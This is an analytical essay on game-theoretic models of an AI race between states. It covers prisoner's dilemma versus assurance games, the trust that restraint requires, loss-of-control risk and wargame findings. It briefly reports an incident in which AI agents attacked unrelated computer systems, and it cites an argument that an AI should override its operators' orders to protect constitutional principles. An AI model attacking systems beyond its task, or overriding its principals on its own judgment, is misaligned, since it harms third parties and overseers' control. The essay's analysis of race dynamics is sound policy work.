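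The assurance game in the last row depends on two assumptions. The first is that the harm exceeds the gain. If the expected harm were 5 instead of 15, all three rows would be prisoner's dilemmas. The second is that the disaster can happen only once and is about as likely if one state loosens as if both do, which makes sense if the first superintelligence determines the outcome for both states. If each state's loosening added a separate harm of 15 to both, mutual loosening would cause each of them a harm of 30, and a state would do better not to loosen even if its rival did.

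The example also leaves out third parties, even though any developer could cause a disaster that harms everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many actors judge a danger separately, the least cautious one may decide for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. An agreement between two great powers is worth less to both if a third party can cause the same disaster.

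### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman built their 2024 paper around the loss that everyone would share. They addressed it to people who want an American crash programme to build superintelligence, on the model of the Manhattan Project that produced the atomic bomb. Their argument about loss of control runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
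2. States are well informed, act rationally and care about survival above all.
3. A system that can defeat any military can also defeat its maker's. Nuclear weapons need people to use them, whereas superintelligence would act on its own, which is part of its military value.
4. A decisive advantage probably requires the system's abilities to grow extremely fast, because it must outclass every plausible coalition of rivals and their AI.
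5. Fast growth makes control harder, because methods that work on one system may fail on a far more capable one. A race also draws money and people away from research on control.
6. A race therefore threatens the survival of the states that take part, and each would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman take the first two premises from people who favor racing and assume them without defending them. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument is meant to show that people who accept the usual reasons for racing should, for the same reasons, be afraid to race. It cannot show that superintelligence is possible or dangerous.

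Someone who rejects the first premise can avoid the argument's conclusion but gives up the main military reason to race. A government might still want very capable AI for economic growth, and a system that makes a country rich need not be able to defeat its army. Losing control of such a system could harm the country without destroying it. The argument is strongest against people like Aschenbrenner, who expected complete dominance, and weaker against those who want a lead in industry.

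The third step, about how bad a loss of control would be, follows almost by definition, but the fourth and fifth, about how likely it is, are less secure. A state might also reach a decisive advantage by slowly pulling away from its rivals, which would leave more time for research on control. Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely because slow progress would give the rivals time to catch up or intervene. A racer who thinks export controls and good security can stop them could believe in a decisive advantage without believing that control would be especially hard.

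The conclusion also relies heavily on the second premise. A state that wants only to survive gains nothing by building superintelligence if its rival will not, but a state may also want to dominate. In 2024, Amodei hoped that a military lead could bring an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the American position after the Soviet Union collapsed. A government with that ambition might prefer building alone to mutual restraint if it thought the risk was small enough. Katzke and Futerman reply that advocates of racing present their case as defensive. That is a fair answer to the public argument, but it does not establish what governments would want if victory seemed close.

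### National survival and human survival

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, thought that a danger to all of humanity should outrank national rivalry. In work that Katzke and Futerman quote, he argued that no nation can outlive humanity, so a threat to human survival is also a threat to national survival. If states care most about survival, as the realist school of international relations holds, their failure to remove such threats is hard to explain. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy that protects humankind from man-made dangers, from the collapse of civilisation to extinction.

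Katzke and Futerman agree that extinction would end every state, but they deny that a realist state must therefore avoid the risk. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. The United States regards these two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

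The arithmetic is correct, but the choice is easily reversed. In the table below, extinction counts as a loss of 100.

| Version of the example | Expected loss if the US builds | Expected loss if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| As Katzke and Futerman give it | 10 | 20 |
| Chinese dominance is a third as bad as extinction, and China also has a 10 percent chance of losing control | 10 | 8 |
| After a controlled American success, a 15 percent chance of an equally bad Chinese superintelligence remains | 23.5 | 20 |
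| An agreement cuts the chance that China builds to 5 percent | 10 | 5 |

The original numbers leave out any danger from China once the United States has succeeded, any chance that China attacks the project before it is finished, and the possibility that a state that waits learns to control the system better. These omissions favour building. The example also gives no value to the good that a controlled superintelligence could do or the power it would bring, which favours holding back.

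The most important judgment is how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with extinction. During the Cold War, some people said "Better dead than Red". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, saying it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. With a 10 percent risk on both sides, the United States should hold back if it thinks Chinese dominance is less than about 44 percent as bad as extinction.

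The example also shows how much trust restraint may require. If dominance and extinction count as equally bad, the United States should hold back only when it is at least 90 percent sure that China will do the same, and in the example it is 80 percent sure. Katzke and Futerman conclude elsewhere that verification could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, but that conclusion holds only if the risk of losing control is larger than the 10 percent they use here.

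Sears later looked to history for the causes of such failures. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, covers the 1942–1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the 1968–1972 negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He found that great powers act to protect humanity when they agree on the threat, and put national power first when fear of "the Other" is stronger. Which fear is stronger depends on the stability of the balance of power, political leaders' beliefs, and the power and interests of domestic groups. A game between two unified states leaves out the last two causes.

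### Whose loss counts

A matrix with one payoff per country treats each country's citizens, leaders and companies as a single player, but they can rank the same results differently. A company that causes a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars can lose no more than it is worth, while its shareholders keep the profits if all goes well. A president may leave office before the danger arrives. Most citizens would be harmed by a catastrophe but have little influence on how fast a laboratory works. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) adds that networks of firms and people across borders complicate the idea of a national interest.

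People can neglect even a risk of extinction if it seems distant enough. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post by Matthew Rendall, argues that living citizens and their leaders enjoy most of the benefits of nuclear weapons, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. Each generation can take the same risk until war comes. Rendall does not think that people calculate this cynically. In surveys, many Americans and Russians gave nuclear war a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a distant problem that they could do nothing about.

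If AI is similar, leaders could sincerely believe in a shared danger and still not act on it. Rendall is unsure how far the comparison holds, because many people expect the danger from superintelligence to pass once researchers have learned to align it, whereas nuclear deterrence has to work every year. He doubts that alignment would be settled so neatly. Timing may matter more, because a leader who expects the danger within a year or two cannot leave it to a successor. If leaders believe Amodei's short forecasts, they would expect to bear much more of the loss themselves.

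Companies may also influence what a government believes about its rival. Rendall and colleagues cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created and spread almost all of the story that China is racing it to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. Lobbying does not prove that a threat is false, and Rendall and colleagues accept that some of the people involved probably believe what they say. Companies can also have a commercial interest in trading with the rival. Washington has repeatedly relaxed its export controls on advanced chips and now lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile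 with the view that the government simply wants to win.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defends treating the American government as the main player even though companies develop AI. The government can buy strategic capabilities from them, and has awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It may also become more closely involved with these companies, and a rival may regard their capabilities as American power either way. These are good reasons for China to hold the American government responsible, but they do not show that the government controls how carefully the companies work. If it promises restraint but cannot make them comply, China has reason to distrust the promise even if the president means it.

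Winning the AI race may also benefit some people in a country more than others. Katzke and Futerman argue that a few people might win at the expense of everyone else. If superintelligence can overpower foreign armies, the company, project leader or security agency that controls it can also overpower every institution at home, which makes a coup much easier. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of their paper, asks how Congress could oversee such an agency or how courts could enforce their rulings against it.

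An AI that obeys every order would also obey an order to overthrow the constitution. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. They also think winning the race would harm a democracy by concentrating power. That prospect could make most citizens less willing to race, but the few officials who decide may be more willing if they expect to be in control.

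### The Intelligence Rising games

There is little direct evidence on how governments and companies would behave close to superintelligence, because none has been in that position. Some indirect evidence comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

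Players form four teams. Two represent the American and Chinese governments, and two represent technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It may keep either choice secret. All teams decide before they learn what the others have done, and a facilitator works out the results. There is an American election every second turn, which the facilitator decides by rolling dice and considering events in the game. A team that develops the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe. Several teams often reach this stage on the last turn, and the story ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe.

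Players who represented China and its company usually acted as one team, while the American government had to win its companies over, often with resources or favourable regulation. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones did. In public-private partnerships, American companies often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced AI. Elections distracted the American team, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and existing agreements.

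Companies also spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners on it near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the subject well. In the few games where parties agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one usually broke the agreement. In quite a few other games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader.

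Games ended better when states worked together or paused before reaching the most advanced systems. Almost every game had at least one team that championed safety, which helped but did not guarantee a good result.

The designers wrote into the rules that a loss of control would harm everyone, so the games are not evidence that it would. Teams deployed anyway, but this does not establish that they were in a prisoner's dilemma. A team in an assurance game also deploys if it expects the others to, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues recorded what players did, not what they would have preferred if they had trusted one another. The broken agreements are better evidence that players were tempted to cheat, but some may have broken a promise because they expected their rival to do so first.

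The findings warrant caution for other reasons too. A game lasts a few hours, and players who gamble with humanity's future face no real consequences. The designers made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and they built the game so that companies would outpace governments that did not act early. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and supplied the observations, and they filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the patterns are reported without counts. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America, so the unity of the Chinese teams may reflect what Westerners believe about China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, which weakens the finding about elections.

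Given these limits, the games are more useful for finding weaknesses in a two-player model than for estimating how likely a race is. They suggest that an American promise of restraint could fail even if the government that made it preferred mutual restraint, because a company could deploy first or a new president could abandon the promise. A Chinese government that foresees either possibility would demand more than evidence of the current president's good intentions.

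## When the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game

A state that loosens oversight while its rival keeps it gets a better chance of winning but a greater risk of disaster. The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma if the better chance outweighs the added risk, and in an assurance game if it doesn't. Abraham and colleagues compare the two in their RAND study, using a model simple enough to show exactly where one game turns into the other and how sure a state must be that its rival will keep oversight before keeping its own is the better choice.

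### The RAND model

When the model is applied to oversight, the baseline path to AGI represents restraint and the accelerated path represents loosening oversight. The two countries choose only once, though Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version with many rounds.

Exactly one of two countries builds AGI. It receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*, which is normally smaller but still positive because a country can adopt what its rival has built. If both countries maintain oversight or both loosen it, each has a 50 percent chance of building AGI. If only one loosens oversight, the other builds AGI with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

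Abraham and colleagues represent the danger with a single number, *c*, the expected harm to each country if either loosens oversight. The harm could come from uncontrolled AI, from misuse such as new weapons of mass destruction, or from conflict between great powers. It is the same whether one country loosens oversight or both do, and both suffer it even if the careful country comes first. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries agree about all these amounts.

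A country's expected payoff is then the average of *A* and *B*, weighted by its chance of coming first, minus *c* if anyone has loosened oversight. The last two columns below use illustrative values of *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3.

| Outcome for a country | Expected payoff | *c* = 8 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 70 | 70 |
| Loosen alone (T) | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 74 | 62 |
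| Both loosen (P) | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 62 | 50 |
| Restrain alone (S) | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 50 | 38 |
| Game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

To find the point where the game changes, subtract R from T:

T − R = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

The gain from loosening oversight, *g*, is the speed advantage multiplied by the winner's advantage, or (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). In the example it is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If *g* is greater than *c*, a country does better by loosening oversight even when its rival keeps it, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater than *g*, a country does better by keeping oversight when its rival does, and the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

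A country also has to consider a rival that loosens. Here the comparison is between P and S:

P − S = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) = *g*

The loss *c* has dropped out because both countries suffer it once either has loosened oversight. In this model, a country whose rival is careless does better by being careless too, however bad the disaster. Fear of disaster can stop a country from exploiting a careful rival, but it gives the country no reason to stay careful when its rival is not.

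The model includes no risk from careful development, so *c* stands for the extra risk that loosening oversight adds. Suppose each country's payoff would fall by 200 if AI escaped control. If loosening raises the chance of this from zero to 10 percent, *c* is 20 and the game is an assurance game. If the chance is already 8 percent with good oversight, and loosening raises it to 10 percent, *c* is only 4 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who is very afraid of AI can therefore see little reason to keep human oversight if he thinks it hardly reduces the danger, though he might support a ban.

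### Required trust

Abraham and colleagues point out that a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so they recommend verification. They do not calculate how confident a country must be that its rival will not accelerate in order to hold back itself, but we can calculate this from their payoffs.

Let *q* again be the probability that the rival keeps its oversight. Loosening brings a gain of *g* whatever the rival does. It adds the cost *c* only if the rival is careful, since a careless rival has already exposed both countries to the harm. The expected cost of loosening is therefore *qc*, and restraint is the better choice when *qc* is greater than *g*, or

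*q* > *g*/*c*

In the example with *c* = 20, the required trust is 12/20, or 60 percent. At that level, restraint is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 38 = 57.2, and loosening is worth the same, 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 50 = 57.2. If *c* rises to 40, the required trust falls to 30 percent. If *c* is 8, the formula gives 150 percent, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. When *c* is more than twice *g*, a state should keep its oversight even if it thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or loosen its own.

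The rival makes the same calculation, so a state also has to consider what the rival thinks of it. Suppose each state will keep its oversight only if it is at least 60 percent confident that the other will too, and both are 70 percent confident. If one comes to believe that the other's confidence has dropped to 50 percent, it will expect the other to loosen oversight and will loosen its own first. A state that wants its rival to stay careful therefore has to show that it trusts the rival, as well as be trustworthy itself.

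Without the required trust, two states race even though both would prefer to hold back, so the fact that they race does not show that racing serves their interests. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people in AI may be racing even though going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

Mutual distrust can even lead both states to race when each expects to end up worse off than if nobody had ever built AGI. With *c* = 80, both countries get −10 if both loosen oversight, but a country that restrains alone gets −22. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" of this kind, in which players deploy AGI early although they expect a loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In that model, whoever comes second has no chance of controlling the technology, so even a poor chance of control is a reason to go first.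 In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to delay or deploy. In the RAND model, this is true only if the rival is certain to loosen oversight. A worse catastrophe makes a race more damaging once it has begun, but if the rival may hold back, it also lowers the trust that two states need to avoid racing. At *c* = 80, the required trust is just 15 percent.

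### How speed changes the result

The table shows the effect of speed by varying *x*, the careful state's chance of beating a hasty one. It keeps the prizes at 100 and 40 and lists the required trust wherever the game is an assurance game.

| Careful state's chance of winning (*x*) | Gain from loosening (*g*) | *c* = 8 | *c* = 20 | *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 | 38% | 15% | 8% |
| 0.40 | 6 | 75% | 30% | 15% |
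| 0.30 | 12 | Prisoner's dilemma | 60% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 18 | Prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 24 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | 60% |

With *c* = 20, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when *x* falls below one sixth. Long before *x* falls that far, restraint requires more trust than rival powers usually have. An assurance game that requires 90 percent trust will in practice look much like a prisoner's dilemma, although better information about the rival could still change the outcome.

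With these prizes, the speed advantages of 32 and 18 percentage points in the model by Roussel and colleagues would put *g* at about 19 and 11. At *c* = 20, the required trust would be 95 percent for the larger advantage and 54 percent for the smaller. The required trust depends heavily on how much speed a state gains by loosening oversight, which nobody has measured.

A state can also speed up its oversight without its rival's consent. If a laboratory learns to review training runs faster, *x* rises. An increase from 0.3 to 0.4 halves the required trust at *c* = 20, from 60 to 30 percent, and turns the prisoner's dilemma at *c* = 8 into an assurance game. Investment in faster oversight can therefore partly substitute for a treaty.

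A state can gain at most half the difference between the prizes by loosening oversight, which happens when a careful state has no chance against a hasty one. In the example, this maximum is 30. If the expected harm is larger than that, no speed advantage can create a prisoner's dilemma.

If caution made a state more likely to come first, *g* would be negative and the game would be a harmony game. With *x* = 0.55 and *c* = 20, a country gets 70 rather than 47 by showing restraint against a careful rival, and 53 rather than 50 against a careless one. Abraham and colleagues think this is unlikely, but say it could happen if hasty development caused minor accidents and the public backlash stalled progress. They add that this kind of game typically also requires *B* to be greater than *A*. That is a slip, because either reversal alone makes *g* negative, while both together make it positive again.

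The prizes matter as much as speed. Abraham and colleagues assume that the country in second place still gains something, but a government that expects the winner to subjugate it would put *B* below zero. If *B* is −20 instead of 40, *g* doubles to 24, and the assurance game at *c* = 20 becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Two states can agree completely about the danger of AI and still be unable to trust each other, because each is so afraid of what the other would do if it won.

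### When restraint means not building at all

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a different model, in which restraint means that a state does not build superintelligence. If neither state builds, both get zero. If one builds alone and keeps control, it gains a prize *W* and its rival loses the same amount. With probability *p* the AI escapes control, which costs each state *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the risk *p* applies to whichever system does. (*W* here is the value of winning, not the gap between winning and losing.)

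A state that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. It does better by holding back too if this amount is negative, which is the case when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and an assurance game above it. Hunter Ash's claim that the probability of doom must be "well north of 50%" is therefore right only if a disaster is no worse than victory is good. The threshold falls to 10 percent if the disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

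This model has the same structure as RAND's. The gain from building, *g*, is (1 − *p*)*W*, and the shared harm, *c*, is *pD*. The required trust is again *g*/*c*, or (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). At the threshold, where *g* equals *c*, the required trust is 100 percent.

| Loss from disaster compared with the prize | Risk at which the game changes | Risk at which 50 percent trust is enough |
|---|---|---|
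| Equal | 50% | 67% |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 18% |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 2% |

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats a 10 percent risk of disaster as enough to make an agreement feasible if the disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. At exactly 10 percent, however, a state would have to be completely certain that its rival was keeping the agreement. If it saw only a 50 percent chance of that, the risk would have to be almost twice as high before it should hold back. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part, but the threshold doesn't measure how hard they are.

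Ash also made a point that the threshold leaves out. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can fire back, and that threat deters the attacker. A country that has refrained from building superintelligence has no way to retaliate if its rival builds one in secret and keeps it under control. The fear of losing cannot make this game a prisoner's dilemma, but it raises the required trust. Suppose the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and the risk is 20 percent. The required trust is then 44 percent if losing is as bad as winning is good, 62 percent if losing is three times as bad as that, and 80 percent if losing is as bad as the disaster.

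Under an agreement on oversight, by contrast, the fear of losing can restore the prisoner's dilemma, as it did when *B* fell to −20. A ban also removes the whole risk from superintelligence, whereas oversight removes only part of it. This makes *c* larger for a ban, so a ban is easier to sustain.

### When a second careless state adds to the danger

Both models assume that two careless states are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if this were false, but they leave the question to future work. The following extension of their model shows how much the game depends on this assumption.

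Suppose that each state that loosens oversight creates an independent risk *r* of a disaster that costs each state *K*. If one state loosens oversight, each state's expected loss is *rK*. If both do, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *r*)², slightly less than 2*r*. The second state to loosen therefore adds *r*(1 − *r*)*K* to each state's expected loss. Restraint avoids this added loss even when the rival has loosened oversight, so it is the best reply whenever *g* is less than *r*(1 − *r*)*K*.

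With a risk of 10 percent and a loss of 200, a state that loosens alone adds an expected harm of 20, as before, and a state that follows a careless rival adds 18. If *g* is below 18, restraint is dominant and the game is a harmony game. If *g* is above 20, it is a prisoner's dilemma. It is an assurance game only if *g* is between 18 and 20. In the running example *g* is 12, so a state that in the original model needed 60 percent trust now needs none. A state now gets 32 instead of 50 when both loosen, but still gets 38 by showing restraint against a careless rival.

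The zone for the assurance game is this small when the two AI systems are assumed to fail independently. That suggests states either should be careful without any assurance or cannot be reassured at all, which is awkward for people who describe the AI race as a problem of trust. But two laboratories that use similar methods may well make the same mistake, and if their systems always fail together, the second adds no risk. The game in the example is a harmony game when the correlation between failures is below one third. With a correlation of one half, it is an assurance game with a required trust of 27 percent.

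The second system's mistakes may also not matter. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. Roussel and colleagues likewise count only the winner's level of safety, although they concede that the loser might still build its own system. Their model still includes a harmony game, because a careful state that keeps its oversight against a hasty rival may win and prevent the disaster. If only the winner's safety counts, the RAND example remains an assurance game, but the required trust rises to 75 percent.

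A second careless state could also make matters much worse than the first did. Two states that race may cut more corners than either would alone, or they may go to war. Suppose a state that loosens alone adds an expected harm of 8, and the harm grows by another 20 if its rival follows. A state then gets 74 by loosening alone, 70 if both restrain, 50 by restraining alone and 42 if both loosen, which makes the game chicken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to this in their matrices when they reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Holding back alone is worth zero in those matrices, so the racers' prisoner's dilemma would have become chicken if they had put the value of a mutual race below zero.

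In all these cases, the game depends on how *g* compares with the harm a state adds by loosening alone and the harm it adds by loosening after its rival has. If *g* is larger than both, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is smaller than both, it is a harmony game. If *g* lies between them, it is an assurance game when loosening alone adds more harm, and chicken when loosening second adds more. In the table, *g* is always 12.

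| How the harm arises | Harm added by loosening alone | Harm added by following a rival | Game | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any loosening brings the same harm | 20 | 0 | Assurance game | 60% |
| Only a hasty winner does harm | 14 | 6 | Assurance game | 75% |
| Two systems with failures correlated at one half | 20 | 9 | Assurance game | 27% |
| Two systems that fail independently | 20 | 18 | Harmony game | None |
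| A mutual race is far more dangerous | 8 | 20 | Chicken | Not applicable |

The assumption that a second careless state adds no risk fits AI agents less well than it fits a superintelligence that settles the outcome for everyone. Many countries run such agents at the same time, and each additional system can also go wrong. States should therefore need less trust in their rivals before they are careful with their own agents, provided that a good part of the damage would fall on themselves.

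Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar division by another route. In their model of two firms, safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more capable system gets ahead of what safety research can handle. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. If safety research moves at a fraction *v* of the firms' top speed, the outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two limits:

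- Below (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that limit and (1 − *v*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *v*)*α*, pacing is still an equilibrium and constant racing no longer is.

In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *v* is one half, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. The risk of 0.9 falls between them, so both equilibria exist. If the firms start even at the edge of safety, each gets 0.40 when both pace and 0.34 when both race. A firm with a small lead does slightly worse by slowing down if its rival never does, getting 0.340 instead of 0.345.

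The middle range corresponds to an assurance game, the highest to a harmony game, and the lowest to something closer to deadlock, because there both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. No prisoner's dilemma appears because the firms see each other's progress at once and can respond, so a firm that speeds up cannot count on its rival to stay slow. The harmony game exists because the risk depends only on the more capable system, so a leader can reduce it by slowing down alone.

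The gap between the two limits is (1 − *v*)*β*. It would be zero if a rival's progress didn't harm a firm, so in this model trust matters only because the firms harm each other. Faster safety research lowers both limits and makes pacing easier. But when risk rises steadily with the distance from safety, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough risk even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI.

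### Matrices that contain the answer

Many writers choose payoffs directly instead of deriving them from speed, prizes and risk. The matrix then shows what they believe about the race but cannot support that belief. It can also go wrong, as it does in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman argue there that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game, and they print this table:

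| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

By convention, the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the row, so a state that cooperates gets 10 instead of 0 against a cooperative rival and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. Cooperation is then always better, which makes this a harmony game. But Katzke and Futerman write that if one player defects, the other does better by defecting too. The table matches this only if the first number belongs to the player who chooses the column. A state then gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice if the state thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above one ninth, or about 11 percent.

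The mistake is only one of notation, but the numbers also make the required trust look low. Katzke and Futerman say a state needs a critical probability that its rival will cooperate, and they expect this probability to be low because mutual cooperation is so much better than mutual defection. But the probability also depends on how bad it is to cooperate alone. If the payoff for cooperating alone were −20 instead of 0, a state would need to be 72 percent confident that its rival would cooperate, even though the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection would be the same. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at the mercy of an adversary as a worst case, which is a reason to choose the lower payoff.

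*Why AGI is not like climate change (2025)* assigns the payoffs the opposite way. It describes overfishing as a prisoner's dilemma that turns into an assurance game over time, because boats that take too many fish leave fewer to catch, everyone can see the damage, and fishermen who meet repeatedly can punish those who cheat. With AGI, the essay argues, a leader's advantage grows with time, the race may be decided only once, and a rival cannot easily see a failure of alignment. It therefore ranks building AGI alone as the best outcome and concludes that the dilemma is permanent. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, also expects a prisoner's dilemma unless developers set up institutions that make cooperation pay.

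The comparison with fishing gives good reason to doubt that *g* will shrink by itself, but it does not show that *g* is greater than *c*, because the ranking leaves out the risk a racer takes with its own system. *Why AGI is not like climate change* concedes this in its reply to objections: if racing makes a state likely to lose control of what it builds, the best outcome in the matrix becomes nearly the worst, and the game moves towards an assurance game. The essay adds that leaders act on what they believe about the prize, whether or not they are right. Since it appeared in July 2025, incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on unrelated computer systems have made some failures of control much easier for outsiders to see.

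*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Root then adds, in turn, powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. For Root, as for Abraham and colleagues, escape from the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how much danger the two governments see in the race itself.

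## Front-runner and laggard in an unequal race

The models in the previous section treat the two states as equals, so both always face the same incentives. Real rivals are rarely evenly matched. A front-runner will probably win even if it takes its time, while a laggard will probably lose unless it takes risks. The two can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still make opposite choices about oversight.

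### Skill, haste and hostility

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which both skill and recklessness help a team to finish first. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus *s*, builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

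If two teams know each other's capabilities, the front-runner always wins, but it may have to take fewer precautions to do so. Suppose its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.2, and would do so because a small chance of success is better than a defeat worth nothing. To be secure, the front-runner must lower its own safety level to 0.3, where the laggard cannot overtake it even by taking no precautions. That leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster. In general, the front-runner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the risk would fall to 40 percent.

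Armstrong and colleagues also asked whether it helps if teams know how capable they are. They drew capabilities at random between 0 and *μ*, so a large *μ* means that skill counts for more than haste. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
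| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's cannot tell whether skipping precautions would be worth the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes that risk if it is weak. When both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the danger comes from close races. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, but less hostile teams are a partial exception. They are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

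Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row rise to 80, 83 and 83 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a similar effect among firms. When more firms divide the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed and less into safety.

### Knowing the rival's progress

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the payoffs but adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, *m*, determines how much a small lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. When *m* is low, research is unpredictable and a state gains little by skipping precautions. As *m* rises, the race usually becomes more dangerous.

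Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. Two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but they cut corners if they learn that they are close. In one simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, the corner-cutting outweighed the reduced competition only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, the race was safer if each state knew the other's capability than if each knew only its own.

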